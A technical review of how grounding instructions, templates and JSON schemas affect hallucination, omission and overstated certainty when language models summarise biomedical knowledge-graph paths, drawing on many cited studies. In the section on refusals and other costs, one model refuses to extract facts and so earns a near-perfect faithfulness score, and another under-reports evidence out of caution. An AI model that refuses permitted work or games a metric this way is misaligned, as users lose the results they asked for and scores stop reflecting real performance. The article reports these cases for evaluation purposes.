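Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. He acknowledges that a test on one article proves little. Larger studies of newer models have measured related errors, and they suggest that the problem persists but that asking a model to be careful does not usually make it worse.

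Belem and colleagues tested models on single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. When rewriting research findings as news, GPT-5.4 raised the certainty of 15.1% of sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 31.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 49.9%. When paraphrasing radiology findings, all three did so for 15–18% of sentences. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the sentences. It matched the consensus of human judges better than the average individual judge did, but the judges often disagreed.

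Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This increase matters for graph summaries because a text-mined fact may already have been reworded several times before it reaches the prompt.

Memory does not seem to be the main cause of changes in certainty. Belem and colleagues asked the models how strongly they believed each scientific claim and found no meaningful correlation between those beliefs and the changes. A model that uses only the supplied facts may therefore still overstate them.

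The instructions helped somewhat. When simply asked to paraphrase a scientific finding, five models, most of them small, made it sound more certain in 26.7% of cases on average. This rate fell to 25.8% with an instruction to preserve the meaning, to 24.6% with "do not hallucinate" added, and to 19.4% with a further instruction to preserve certainty. "Do not hallucinate" is a prohibition much like the accuracy prompt, so the small improvement is evidence against ironic rebound as a general rule. Even with all three instructions, about 40% of the paraphrases were either more certain or less certain than the original.

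Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found a larger benefit in clinical summaries. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b on 1,200 documents with phrases such as "possible pneumonia". With a basic prompt, the models left out roughly half of the conditions and kept the original level of certainty for 43–46% of those they mentioned. A prompt that told them to use only the source, add no diagnoses and keep uncertain statements uncertain raised that range to 56–63%. These figures are approximate because rule-based software picked out the phrases, and reviewers found it correct 82% of the time.

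Models can apparently recognise a condition and still drop it when writing something short. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a statement was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time, so a failure to understand the phrases does not fully explain the models' difficulty.

GPT-5 made a similar error in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*. When asked whether a shoulder operation helps people with muscular dystrophy, GPT-5 wrote that there were no randomised trials but still answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". A path summary could likewise mention the cell lines but reach a conclusion that doesn't take them into account.

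The most useful study for developers is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which examined long research reports that models had written from web sources. A conclusion counts as "smoothed" if the sources support part of it but the whole is stronger or broader than the evidence. The models usually worked from short search excerpts. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The researchers then supplied the full documents, added instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or did both. The table gives the share of conclusions that were materially smoothed.

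| Input and instructions | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search, with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents, with instructions | 12% | 25% |

An instruction to respect the limits of the evidence works best when the prompt also contains those limits. Providing full documents without the instruction helped less, because the models still left out conditions stated in the documents. The percentages are probably too high, since a model did the scoring and a human annotator confirmed only 62% of a sample of the claims it flagged. Every row was scored the same way.

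Singha Roy and colleagues describe models combining separate findings into a conclusion that none of the sources had tested. This error is a particular danger for paths. Suppose that the first step of the metformin path came from liver cells, the second from mice and the third from breast cancer cell lines. Every step could be sound, but nobody would have observed the whole chain in one organism. A summary needs to state the conditions of all three steps to make this clear.

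Some of Peters and Chin-Yee's advice, which was to use Claude or older models, is also outdated in light of these studies. In the reports that Singha Roy and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 smoothed over half of their conclusions on the largest test set, about twice the rate of the two GPT-5.6 models. A developer should test the model that will write the summaries.

### When leaving something out is legitimate

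Every summary leaves something out. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, describe the value of a summary of length L as:

V(L) = R(L) × U(L) / C(L)

R is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, C is the attention that reading requires, and U is whether the reader can act on the text. Shortening a summary at first raises its value because C falls faster than R. Below some length, the text loses the conditions that make its claims valid, so U and the summary's value fall sharply. The formula is a way to think about the problem, and Spitale and Germani do not measure any of its terms.

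The difference between harmless and harmful cuts is easier to see in the metformin path:

| Sentence in the summary | What it leaves out | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Metformin activates AMPK, which suppresses mTORC1." | The third triple | Fewer claims, all supported |
| "Laboratory studies link mTORC1 to breast cancer." | The text mining and the type of study | Less detail, but the main limit remains |
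| "Metformin suppresses mTORC1." | AMPK | An inference that reads like a recorded fact |
| "mTORC1 contributes to breast cancer." | The whole qualifier | A broader claim than the record supports |

A developer who has to save space should cut whole triples before qualifiers, because removing a condition makes the remaining claim broader, and it then needs more evidence than the record provides. Removing a whole triple usually leaves the others as well supported as before. The exception is a triple that contradicts or limits another, because without it the evidence looks stronger than it is.

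How much to cut also depends on the reader. Someone deciding which of 900 Translator results to open may need only the drug, the target and the direction of the effect, but someone choosing a compound for an animal experiment needs to know that the link to the disease comes from cell lines. Spitale and Germani warn that a summary written for the first purpose can easily be used for the second, because people save and share summaries without the question that prompted them. They call this a prediction because nobody has yet tracked it.

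They also note that a short summary may be better than nothing if the reader would never open the source. They propose linking each claim to the passage that supports it, so readers can recover what the summary omitted. Translator's text-mined assertions already come with supporting text, so a summary of the third triple could link to the sentence that names the cell line. Linking to the whole paper would be much less useful, since few readers would search it for one experimental detail.

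## Instructions to stay within the supplied data

Grounding instructions are the easiest remedy for these errors, because a developer only has to add a few sentences to the prompt. They can only prevent errors the model makes, not those already in the data it receives.

### The parts of a grounding prompt

A grounding prompt can be a single line, such as "use only the information below", or a set of instructions, each aimed at a different error.

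| Instruction | Error it targets | How to test whether the model obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Use only these data | Facts from the model's memory | Trace every claim to a triple |
| Add no entities | Fabricated entities, such as LKB1 | Compare the names with those in the path |
| Keep each relation as given | Reversals and changes of sign or strength | Compare each sentence with its triple |
| Keep qualifiers | Lost conditions and evidence | Search for the text of each qualifier |
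| Say when something is missing | Gaps that the model fills by guessing | Leave a field empty and look for the agreed phrase |
| Do not correct the source | Familiar facts in place of odd ones | Supply a false triple and see whether it survives |

The first instruction is the broadest, but the others are still needed, because a model could drop the cell-line qualifier from the metformin path while using only the supplied data.

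The instruction about missing information gives the model an alternative to guessing. *A systematic evaluation and benchmarking of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* used a prompt with an instruction to return a fixed phrase, "insufficient findings", if an abstract had no substantial results. *Trial Files*, which tested ChatGPT on summaries of clinical trials, used a prompt with an instruction to output nothing about an item the abstract did not report. A fixed phrase is better for graph paths because, if a summary doesn't mention the type of evidence, the reader can't tell whether the record lacked it or the model dropped it.

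Instructions can also conflict. The benchmark's prompt included instructions to preserve "essential context and nuance" but also to avoid "unnecessary qualifiers". A model could reasonably treat "in cell lines" as either.

The last instruction is the least intuitive because it tells the model to repeat statements that may be false. It helps readers such as curators, who need to see what the database contains. Without it, a model may replace a false statement in the supplied data with the true one and not tell the reader, as Llama 4 Scout did with the Battle of White Mountain.

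### An example for the metformin path

The following prompt combines all six instructions. It is an untested illustration.

> Report the three database records below in plain sentences, for a reader who cannot see them.
>
> 1. Use only these records. Do not add other knowledge, even if you are sure of it.
> 2. Do not name any gene, protein, drug, disease, identifier or publication that is not in the records.
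> 3. Report every record once, in the order given. Keep the subject as the thing that acts and the object as the thing it acts on. Do not make the relation stronger or weaker.
> 4. After each record, copy its conditions word for word in parentheses.
> 5. If a record has no conditions, write "(conditions not recorded)".
> 6. If a record looks wrong, report it as it stands. Do not correct it or leave it out.
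> 7. Do not link two entities unless a single record links them.
>
> Record 1. Subject: metformin. Relation: increases activity of. Object: AMPK. Conditions: none.
>
> Record 2. Subject: AMPK. Relation: decreases activity of. Object: mTORC1. Conditions: none.
>
> Record 3. Subject: mTORC1. Relation: contributes to. Object: breast cancer. Conditions: text-mined from cell-line studies.

A model that followed every rule might write: "Metformin increases the activity of AMPK (conditions not recorded). AMPK decreases the activity of mTORC1 (conditions not recorded). mTORC1 contributes to breast cancer (text-mined from cell-line studies)."

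This is accurate but hardly easier to read than the records. It also omits the conclusion that would interest a drug-repurposing team, that metformin might hold back breast cancer. A developer who wants that conclusion could replace rule 7 with a request for one final sentence that begins "Hypothesis, not in the records:". The model could then include its inference, and the reader would know that it isn't a recorded fact.

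The prompt labels the subject and object of each record instead of using arrows, so the model doesn't have to infer the roles from word order. Rule 4 requires copying rather than paraphrasing because a program can search for an exact string.

### Why an instruction guarantees nothing

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, write the probability of a text y, given a prompt x, as a product over its tokens:

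P(y | x) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

One account describes a hallucination as a case in which an ungrounded text has a higher probability than a grounded one. An instruction is part of the model's input, so adding one changes the probability of every token that follows. If the supplied data doesn't mention LKB1, a ban on new entities should make "LKB1" less likely to follow "Metformin, acting through". But "LKB1" stays in the model's vocabulary with a probability above zero, so the model can still choose it.

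Small probabilities matter when a system writes many summaries. Suppose an instruction cuts the chance that a summary contains a fabricated entity from 5% to 1%. For the 900 results of the Translator query about the gene MET, the expected number of faulty summaries would fall from 45 to 9, but nobody would know which summaries were faulty.

The same prompt can also produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 open models received unsafe clinical instructions and chose between safe and harmful actions. Brief reminders to verify or escalate such requests lowered the rate of harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. Across ten repeats of the same request, the models gave the same category of response every time in 80.4% of cases. The study measured obedience to unsafe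 instructions, not faithfulness to supplied data, but a developer who tests a grounding prompt only once on each path can likewise miss bad answers that other runs would produce.

Anh-Hoang and colleagues also propose a measure of how much wording matters. "Prompt sensitivity" is the average distance between a model's hallucination rate under each prompt, Hᵢ, and its mean rate over all n prompts, H̄:

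PS = (1/n) Σᵢ |Hᵢ − H̄|

If three prompts gave rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the sensitivity would be (10 + 0 + 10)/3, or about 6.7 percentage points. A matching measure compares models on the same prompt. The median was 0.079 for prompts and 0.057 for models, so wording mattered at least as much as the choice of model. The tests used general benchmarks and older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the relative effects may be different for current models.

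### Vague requests and checkable rules

An instruction to avoid inaccuracies doesn't specify what counts as inaccurate, which may be one reason the accuracy prompt of Peters and Chin-Yee backfired. "Metformin suppresses mTORC1" is accurate pharmacology, so a request for accuracy is unlikely to prevent a model from including it. Rule 7 of the example prompt does forbid it, because no single record links metformin and mTORC1.

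Models don't always follow precise rules either. In *Confidence without consensus?*, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote abstracts for urology studies. The models were told to write 230–250 words and to check the count before answering, yet 35 of the 45 abstracts ran over 250 words. The narrow range probably made this rule unusually hard to follow. The biomedical benchmark allowed 15–100 words, and most of its summaries stayed within that range.

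Breaches of a precise rule are easy to find. A word counter can pick out the 35 overlong abstracts in seconds. The urology prompt also prohibited fabrication, inference and extrapolation, but to check for those, someone has to compare every statement with the source data.

Some developers therefore pair an instruction with a program that enforces it. The bedside monitoring system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives the model every number it should mention and tells it to introduce nothing else. A filter then rejects any text containing a number it cannot trace to the prompt. The paper notes that this "bounds fabrication but not misinterpretation". A similar filter for names would catch LKB1 in a path summary but let through "mTORC1 suppresses AMPK".

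The protocol for *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* has a stricter rule for extracting concepts from clinical notes. The model must copy text exactly from the note, and a program will discard anything that does not appear there word for word. A summary's qualifiers can be copied in the same way, although a readable summary cannot consist entirely of copied text.

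### Turning triples into sentences "as is"

The most relevant test of a grounding instruction is the OMNIA study, in which Ieng and colleagues used Mistral-7B to turn triples into sentences. In their simple prompt, they supplied a triple and asked for a sentence. In the explicit prompt, they told the model to transform the triple "as is", "no matter if it is valid or not", and not to rephrase false facts or use negative constructions. They wrote these instructions because the model sometimes produced a judgment of whether a triple was true instead of rewording it.

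The model kept the meaning of 462 of 500 triples with the simple prompt and all 500 with the explicit one. This is good evidence that telling a model not to correct the source can work, even with a small model.

It is weaker evidence about biomedical paths because the triples came from CoDEx-M, a general-knowledge dataset derived from Wikidata, and the model received them one at a time. A model that handles one triple per prompt cannot skip a middle step, merge two relations or add a conclusion about the whole chain. The sample also included false triples, which can lead a model to make corrections, so the simple prompt might do better on a graph whose facts are mostly true.

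Errors on single triples would add up over a path. If a model altered 7.6% of triples, as it did with the simple prompt, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in a three-triple path would be 1 − 0.924³, or about 21%. A perfect score on 500 triples is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6% per triple, which would affect just under 2% of three-triple paths. The team also refined its prompts over several rounds, and if it used the same triples to do so, the perfect score somewhat overstates the model's accuracy.

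### Planted errors in clinical cases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested a different kind of instruction, which they called a "mitigation prompt". They wrote 300 short clinical cases, each with one invented laboratory test, sign or disease, and had physicians validate them. Six models produced 5,400 responses under default settings, with the mitigation prompt, or at temperature 0.

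The invented terms included "Casper-Lew Syndrome" and a blood test called "serum neurostatin", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* (2025). One model described the syndrome as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% without the mitigation prompt.

In a follow-up, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, planted invented details in cases for GPT-5.

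| Model | Hallucination rate by default | With the mitigation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

By default, GPT-5 accepted the invented details more often than GPT-4o, but with the prompt it accepted them less often. A model's default behaviour therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will respond to an instruction, and developers should repeat the test with each new model.

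Setting the temperature to 0 brought no significant improvement, which is a further reason not to rely on temperature as a safeguard.

The mitigation prompt was almost the opposite of a grounding instruction. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes it as a one-line caution that the supplied information might be inaccurate. HealthDay quotes the researchers as saying that it told the model to "use only clinically validated information and acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating". This encouraged the model to check the input against what it had learned in training, whereas a grounding instruction tells it to set that knowledge aside.

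The study also used a different definition of error. A response counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). A response that expressed doubt or simply avoided the detail counted as correct. In a report of database records, some of these verdicts would be reversed:

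| Response to an invented disease in the input | Omar and colleagues | Report of a graph path |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats it as given | Hallucination | Faithful |
| Adds symptoms for it | Hallucination | Fabricated finding |
| Leaves it out | Correct | Omission |
| Repeats it and questions it | Correct | Faithful, if the doubt is clearly separate |

The rates therefore show that a short instruction can change how a model treats doubtful input, and that the size of the change varies greatly between models. They do not measure how often models would be unfaithful to a path.

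### When the supplied data are false

Grounding instructions do not correct errors in the graph itself. If a text-mining program misreads a paper and adds the false record "AMPK increases activity of mTORC1", a model that follows the example prompt will repeat it as fact. Without rules 1 and 6, the model might have corrected the error from what it learned in training.

*MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with misleading context, includes a "context-faithful" prompt that was meant to make models follow the supplied text. For one type of context, a model that obeys this prompt will give the wrong answer that the benchmark uses as a lure.

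Models often accept false statements that look official. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study that ran more than a million prompts on nine models and found that they can repeat false medical claims placed in hospital notes. In one example, reported in HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the researchers added a recommendation to "drink cold milk" to the discharge summary of a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. A database record looks at least as official as a hospital note, and a grounding instruction gives the model another reason to accept it.

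A summary can also entrench a false record. The sentence "AMPK increases the activity of mTORC1" reads more like established knowledge than a text-mined triple with a warning beside it does. If someone published the summary and another program mined it, the error could return to a graph, apparently supported by a second source.

A possible compromise is to have the model report every record unchanged and then list, under a separate heading, any that seem to conflict with established knowledge. This would keep the report faithful to the data while still using the model's background information. But it could wrongly flag new or surprising findings, which are often the reason for searching the graph.

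### Which instruction does the work

Hardly any studies have tested the parts of a grounding prompt separately. Only 5 of the 21 sources in the scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* were empirical studies or model evaluations. The rest were reviews, conceptual papers and opinion articles.

*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucinations in summaries of prostate cancer literature but did not vary its prompts to try to limit them, which the researchers list as a limitation. Ten models summarised titles and abstracts, and five models then checked each fact in the summaries against the source. A fact counted as a hallucination if at least three of the five rejected it. The rate was 9.6% for the models' scientific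 summaries and 40.6% for plain-language summaries by people.

The comparison with people is also weaker evidence than it seems. The human summaries came from a different dataset and were written for lay readers. Stenzl and colleagues suggest that the writers added background to help those readers. The checkers compared each summary only with the title and abstract, so even a correct detail from the body of the paper could count as a hallucination. The ten models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are no longer current.

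Belem and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of one instruction, because they added instructions one after another. The instruction to preserve certainty, which named the error, helped most, but it came last and might have helped less without the other two.

When a prompt changes several things at once, like the detailed gene-ranking prompt of Kafkas and colleagues, it is hard to tell which change produced the effect. *MisleadQA* has the same limitation, since its context-faithful prompt changed three things at once: the use of context, the reliance on outside knowledge and the option to abstain.

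A developer could test the six instructions with eight prompts: one with none of them, one with all six, and six that each leave out one. With 100 paths, this would take 800 summaries. Some paths should have missing conditions and some should have deliberately false triples, so that the instructions about those problems can be tested. Counting each type of error separately would also help, using a taxonomy like the one proposed for medical summaries in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). However, 100 paths would reveal only large effects. If leaving out an instruction raised the number of faulty summaries from two to five, chance could easily explain the difference.

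### Refusals and other costs

A model can score well on faithfulness by refusing to answer. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) tested whether models could find and use facts in long documents, with and without an instruction not to make things up. The instruction brought most models close to a perfect faithfulness score. For ChatGPT-5-mini, however, the high scores coincided with a complete failure to extract the facts, because it refused to answer. The paper calls this "faithfulness masking".

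The same could happen with path summaries. A summary that stated only "the data are insufficient" would contain no fabricated entities or reversed relations, but it would report none of the three triples in the metformin path. Entity precision is therefore misleading unless the scorer also reports the share of triples the summary states correctly.

Scoring can also penalise a model for declining when it should. The later paper on the biomedical benchmark, *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, reports that its metrics compared the phrase "insufficient findings" with the reference text, like any other summary. A model that used the phrase correctly would probably score badly on any measure of overlap.

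Instructions to stay within the supplied data may also make a model too cautious, which is less obvious than a refusal. In *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, a model with a "context-only" prompt judged whether abstracts supported candidate drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Experts checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 82%. In every disagreement, the model had called weak or indirect evidence "neutral" where the experts read it as positive. The experts found no fabrications, which the researchers credit to the prompt. But the audit didn't test the same model under a looser prompt, and choosing a label leaves little room for fabrication. In a path summary, similar caution might turn "contributes to" into "may be linked to", which understates the record.

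In *MisleadQA*, the context-faithful prompt lowered accuracy even where the context had been helpful. With one type of context, six models answered 98.68% of questions correctly under the original prompt but only 91.26% under the context-faithful one. Abstentions account for little of the drop, as they rose only from 0.16% to 0.80%. The models chose the lure more often, up from 0.57% to 3.11%, and other responses rose from 0.59% to 4.83%.

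Longer instructions may make summaries worse. In the pilot study *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025), slightly more complex instructions made summaries of scientific abstracts less similar in meaning to the abstracts. Repeating context in the prompt helped. The study scored similarity automatically, which may miss a reversed relation, so it is only weak evidence against long prompts, but it is still a reason to drop any instruction that makes no difference in testing.

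For some data, it may be best not to use the model at all. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system whose model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers told the model to use only the supplied input and add no new values, and they required nurses to check every note. They still judged the risk unacceptable for vital signs, so the software now displays those directly, while the model continues to summarise narrative reports. The same division would suit a graph path, with software printing the identifiers, doses and types of evidence beside the model's sentences.

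## Templates, schemas and other limits on the form of the output

A grounding instruction concerns the content of a model's answer. Developers can also limit the answer's form, with anything from a word count to a list of permitted words. Software can enforce some of these limits by blocking any output that breaks them, so they don't depend on the model following instructions. The table lists the limits from loosest to strictest, as they would apply to the metformin path.

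| Limit | Example | What it can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | At most 60 words | A short text, if software cuts it off | Lost steps and qualifiers |
| Headed template | Headings "Mechanism" and "Evidence" | Nothing, though a missing heading is easy to spot | Any error under a heading |
| "Unknown" option | "Not recorded" as a permitted type of evidence | A truthful value exists for an empty field | The model guesses anyway |
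| JSON schema | Fields for subject, relation, object and evidence | Every field is present and has the right type, if software enforces the schema | Wrong values |
| Closed list | The subject must be one of the path's four entities | No fabricated names in that field, if software enforces the list | Reversals and wrong combinations |
| Constrained decoding | Software blocks every next token that would break the schema or list | A finished output obeys the rules | Any error that the rules allow |

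JSON is a text format made of named fields, which programs can read easily. A JSON schema describes which fields an answer must have and what each may contain.

### Length limits

Models often exceed a word limit set in the prompt, as they did with the urology abstracts. A token limit set in the software is always enforced, but it may cut the summary off in the middle of a sentence. A summary of the metformin path that was cut off early would lose the end of the path, which contains the disease and the only qualifier.

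Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, measured how many entities models miss when they reach a token limit. They trained nine open models to list and label every clinical entity in sentences from Japanese case reports. With a limit of 900 tokens, each model reached the limit on 79 to 87 of the 433 test sentences. These sentences, about a fifth of the total, contained about half of the entities. Models with at least 13 billion parameters found 57–59% of the entities in the sentences where they reached the limit and 91–94% in the rest.

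The long sentences may also have been harder, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. But when the researchers raised the limit from 900 tokens to 2,600 or 4,096, every model's F1 score rose by 0.052 to 0.085, mostly because the models missed fewer entities. In the study's main comparison, the eight larger models scored below two older systems of a different type at 900 tokens, but above them at the higher limits.

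A three-triple path is too short for this to matter, but it might matter for a prompt that contains all nine of Translator's paths for etoposide, especially if the model's reasoning counts towards the limit.

### A format that requires omission

Some rules about form require a summary to leave out information that a database report should keep. *ADAPATH* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used summaries of PrimeKG paths to build a benchmark of biomedical questions. Its prompt asked GPT-5.4 for two to four sentences and banned the names of the intermediate entities and the answer, which the model had to paraphrase using descriptions from the graph. The names were banned because the questions test whether a search system can find a path without being given its steps.

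If breast cancer were the answer, a summary of the metformin path under these rules might read: "Metformin activates an enzyme that responds to low energy in the cell. This enzyme restrains a protein complex that promotes growth and contributes to a common cancer." The relations are correct, but the text names neither AMPK nor mTORC1, so its path entity coverage is 0 out of 2 and a curator could not look up either step. A scorer needs to know which prompt the model received, because this summary does everything this prompt asks but would be a poor answer to one that asks for every record.

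Kim and colleagues give no error rate for the summaries, but their question-answering results are indirect evidence that the summaries kept useful information. The table shows how often their search system, running on Llama 3.1 70B, found the right answer.

| What the question revealed about the path | Two-step paths | Three-step paths |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the intermediate entities | 61.3% | 62.2% |
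| A paraphrase based on the summary | 62.5% | 53.9% |
| Nothing about the steps | 50.5% | 44.2% |

The paraphrases were as useful as the names on two-step paths but less useful on three-step paths, where a summary has more to describe in the same few sentences.

### Headed templates in clinical notes

The most detailed evidence on templates comes from Asgari and colleagues, who tested 18 configurations of prompts and workflow on 25 transcripts of medical consultations each, producing 450 notes. GPT-4 wrote the notes in all but one configuration, for which doctors wrote them as a comparison. Two doctors checked each sentence of a note against the transcript, then checked each sentence of the transcript for relevant information missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

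| | Sentences checked | Sentences with the error | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 |

The two rates make omissions look only about twice as common as hallucinations because they have different denominators. Per note, there were about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, a ninefold difference. However, 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications, 30% negated a relevant fact, 17% mixed up unrelated topics and 10% asserted a cause that nobody had mentioned.

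The averages combine good and bad configurations. The next table compares five configurations, with counts for 25 notes each. A dash means the paper does not state the figure.

| Experiment | Output | Major hallucinations | All hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Headed template | 4 | 9 | 24 | 114 |
| 8 | More detailed template, new style rules, "unknown" status | 1 | – | 10 | 74 |
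| 5 | Note written from a list of extracted facts | 25 | 54 | 47 | 188 |
| 6 | JSON | – | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| 11 | JSON with style rules and fixed headings | 2 | 3 | 0 | 54 |

Between experiments 3 and 8, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. The grounding instruction cannot explain the improvement, because both prompts banned anything the transcript did not mention and required the model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where information was missing.

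The new template also described what belonged under each heading, set a format for medicines and gave each medical problem a status, which could be "unknown". New style rules required quantities and every important negative finding. The later prompt dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death". Because these changes happened together, the study cannot show which one helped, but asking for negative findings and quantities is an obvious way to reduce omissions.

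The counts are small. If the two prompts were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 more than a third of the time. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is more convincing, since chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. But that figure assumes the errors were independent, and they probably weren't, because one poor note can contain several omissions.

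Experiment 5 added a step in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Compared with experiment 3, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. This result may not apply to graph summaries. A graph path is also a list of short facts, but it doesn't have to be extracted from a transcript, and the paper does not separate errors in the list from errors in the note.

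### The same notes in JSON

In experiments 6, 9, 10 and 11, GPT-4 had to fill in a JSON schema through "function calling", a feature that makes a model return named fields for other software. Between experiments 6 and 11, major omissions fell from 61 to 0, minor omissions from 130 to 54, and total hallucinations from 4 to 3.

Telling the model what to include probably mattered more than the file format. Experiment 6 already used JSON, and its prompt banned additions and required "[NOT MENTIONED]" in empty fields, yet it had more than twice as many major omissions as the headed template of experiment 3. The later prompts added the style rules about negative findings and quantities, and the last one also narrowed the task to clinical problems and fixed the headings. For a path summary, the equivalent would be a template with separate fields for each relation's direction and each qualifier.

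A more elaborate template is not always better. Experiment 16, which used a new template-driven method, had more major hallucinations and minor omissions than experiment 8.

These results apply only loosely to graph paths. The input was conversation, from which a model has to select what matters, and the only model tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Asgari and colleagues also refined their prompts on the same kind of transcripts they used for scoring, so the best configurations might do worse on new material. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which sells clinical documentation software, although they declared no competing interests.

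### Required fields with no "unknown" option

A template can cause fabrication if it requires information that the data do not contain. For example, the first two triples of the metformin path have no recorded evidence. If a schema has a required field for the type of evidence, with the options "cell-line study", "animal study" and "clinical trial", no option is true for those two triples, so the model has to invent an answer or break the format.

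*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models in this situation. One input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies. The models had to describe how people had reacted. They answered in free text, in JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option, or in JSON with required fields and no such option. The table shows how often each model invented a reaction.

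| Model | Free text | JSON with the option | JSON without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine open models (range) | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |

The format's effect is clearest in GPT-5.5, which always invented a reaction when it had no way to say that there was no evidence, and almost never did otherwise. In the strictest format, Haiku and Opus mostly avoided inventing reactions by refusing to fill in the form, which a program would treat as a failed request. An "unknown" option made little difference to most open models, which tended to invent reactions in free text too.

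The type of field also mattered. In a second test, the models received support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The customer's mood was a required choice from a fixed list, and GPT-5.5 invented it in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted any text and it could write "no quote available". Fixed lists of evidence types or species carry the same risk.

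A grounding instruction may not solve the problem. An instruction not to infer people's feelings cut invention in free text from 39% to 4%, but had no effect on four of six models when the schema required an answer. Usman ran only ten trials per model in this part of the study, the inputs were artificial and non-medical, and newer versions of the commercial models now exist. The conflict remains, though, because no model can fill a required field and stay faithful to the data when the data don't contain the answer.

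Clinical developers already give models ways to mark information as missing or unclear. The extraction prompt in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) tells the model to write "not_documented" in fields with fixed options and null for unknown counts. For lists, however, it requires at least the entry "other" when the hospital note is unclear. This is a weaker choice because "other" suggests that the note recorded something outside the listed categories.

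With graph data, a safer solution is for the software to find the empty qualifiers before it calls the model, write "not recorded" for them itself, and leave those fields out of the schema.

### Lists with a minimum length

A schema can also lead a model to invent entries by requiring more than the source contains. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open models to list items from 558 documents, such as the requests in an email. Seventy of the documents were excerpts from clinical case reports. The table covers documents with fewer items than the schema or prompt required.

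| Instruction about length | Lists with too many entries |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| Maximum, shown to the model | 35.7% |
| Minimum, shown to the model | 55.4% |
| Minimum, enforced by constrained decoding | 90.1% |
| Enforced minimum, with "N/A" permitted | 51.0% |

In one example, the schema required at least three requests, but the email contained only one. Qwen3.5-9B listed that request, another sentence from the email and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

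Most of the extra entries were real text from the document, and with a minimum shown, 46.6% of them passed a test of whether the entry appeared in the source. Telling the models that a shorter list was fine removed the effect on average but raised the share of true items they missed from 17.0% to 24.3%. Sending a short list back with an error message was worse. Among the lists Qwen3.5-9B had to redo, the share with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0%.

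A schema designed for three-step paths could easily lead a model to add a triple that a shorter path doesn't contain. The celiprolol path has only two triples, so a model that had to list three might add "celiprolol decreases the activity of COL1A1". Both names are in the path, but the claim is an inference. The remedy is to have the software count the triples in each path and set the required length to match. Requiring the exact number also stops the model from skipping a step.

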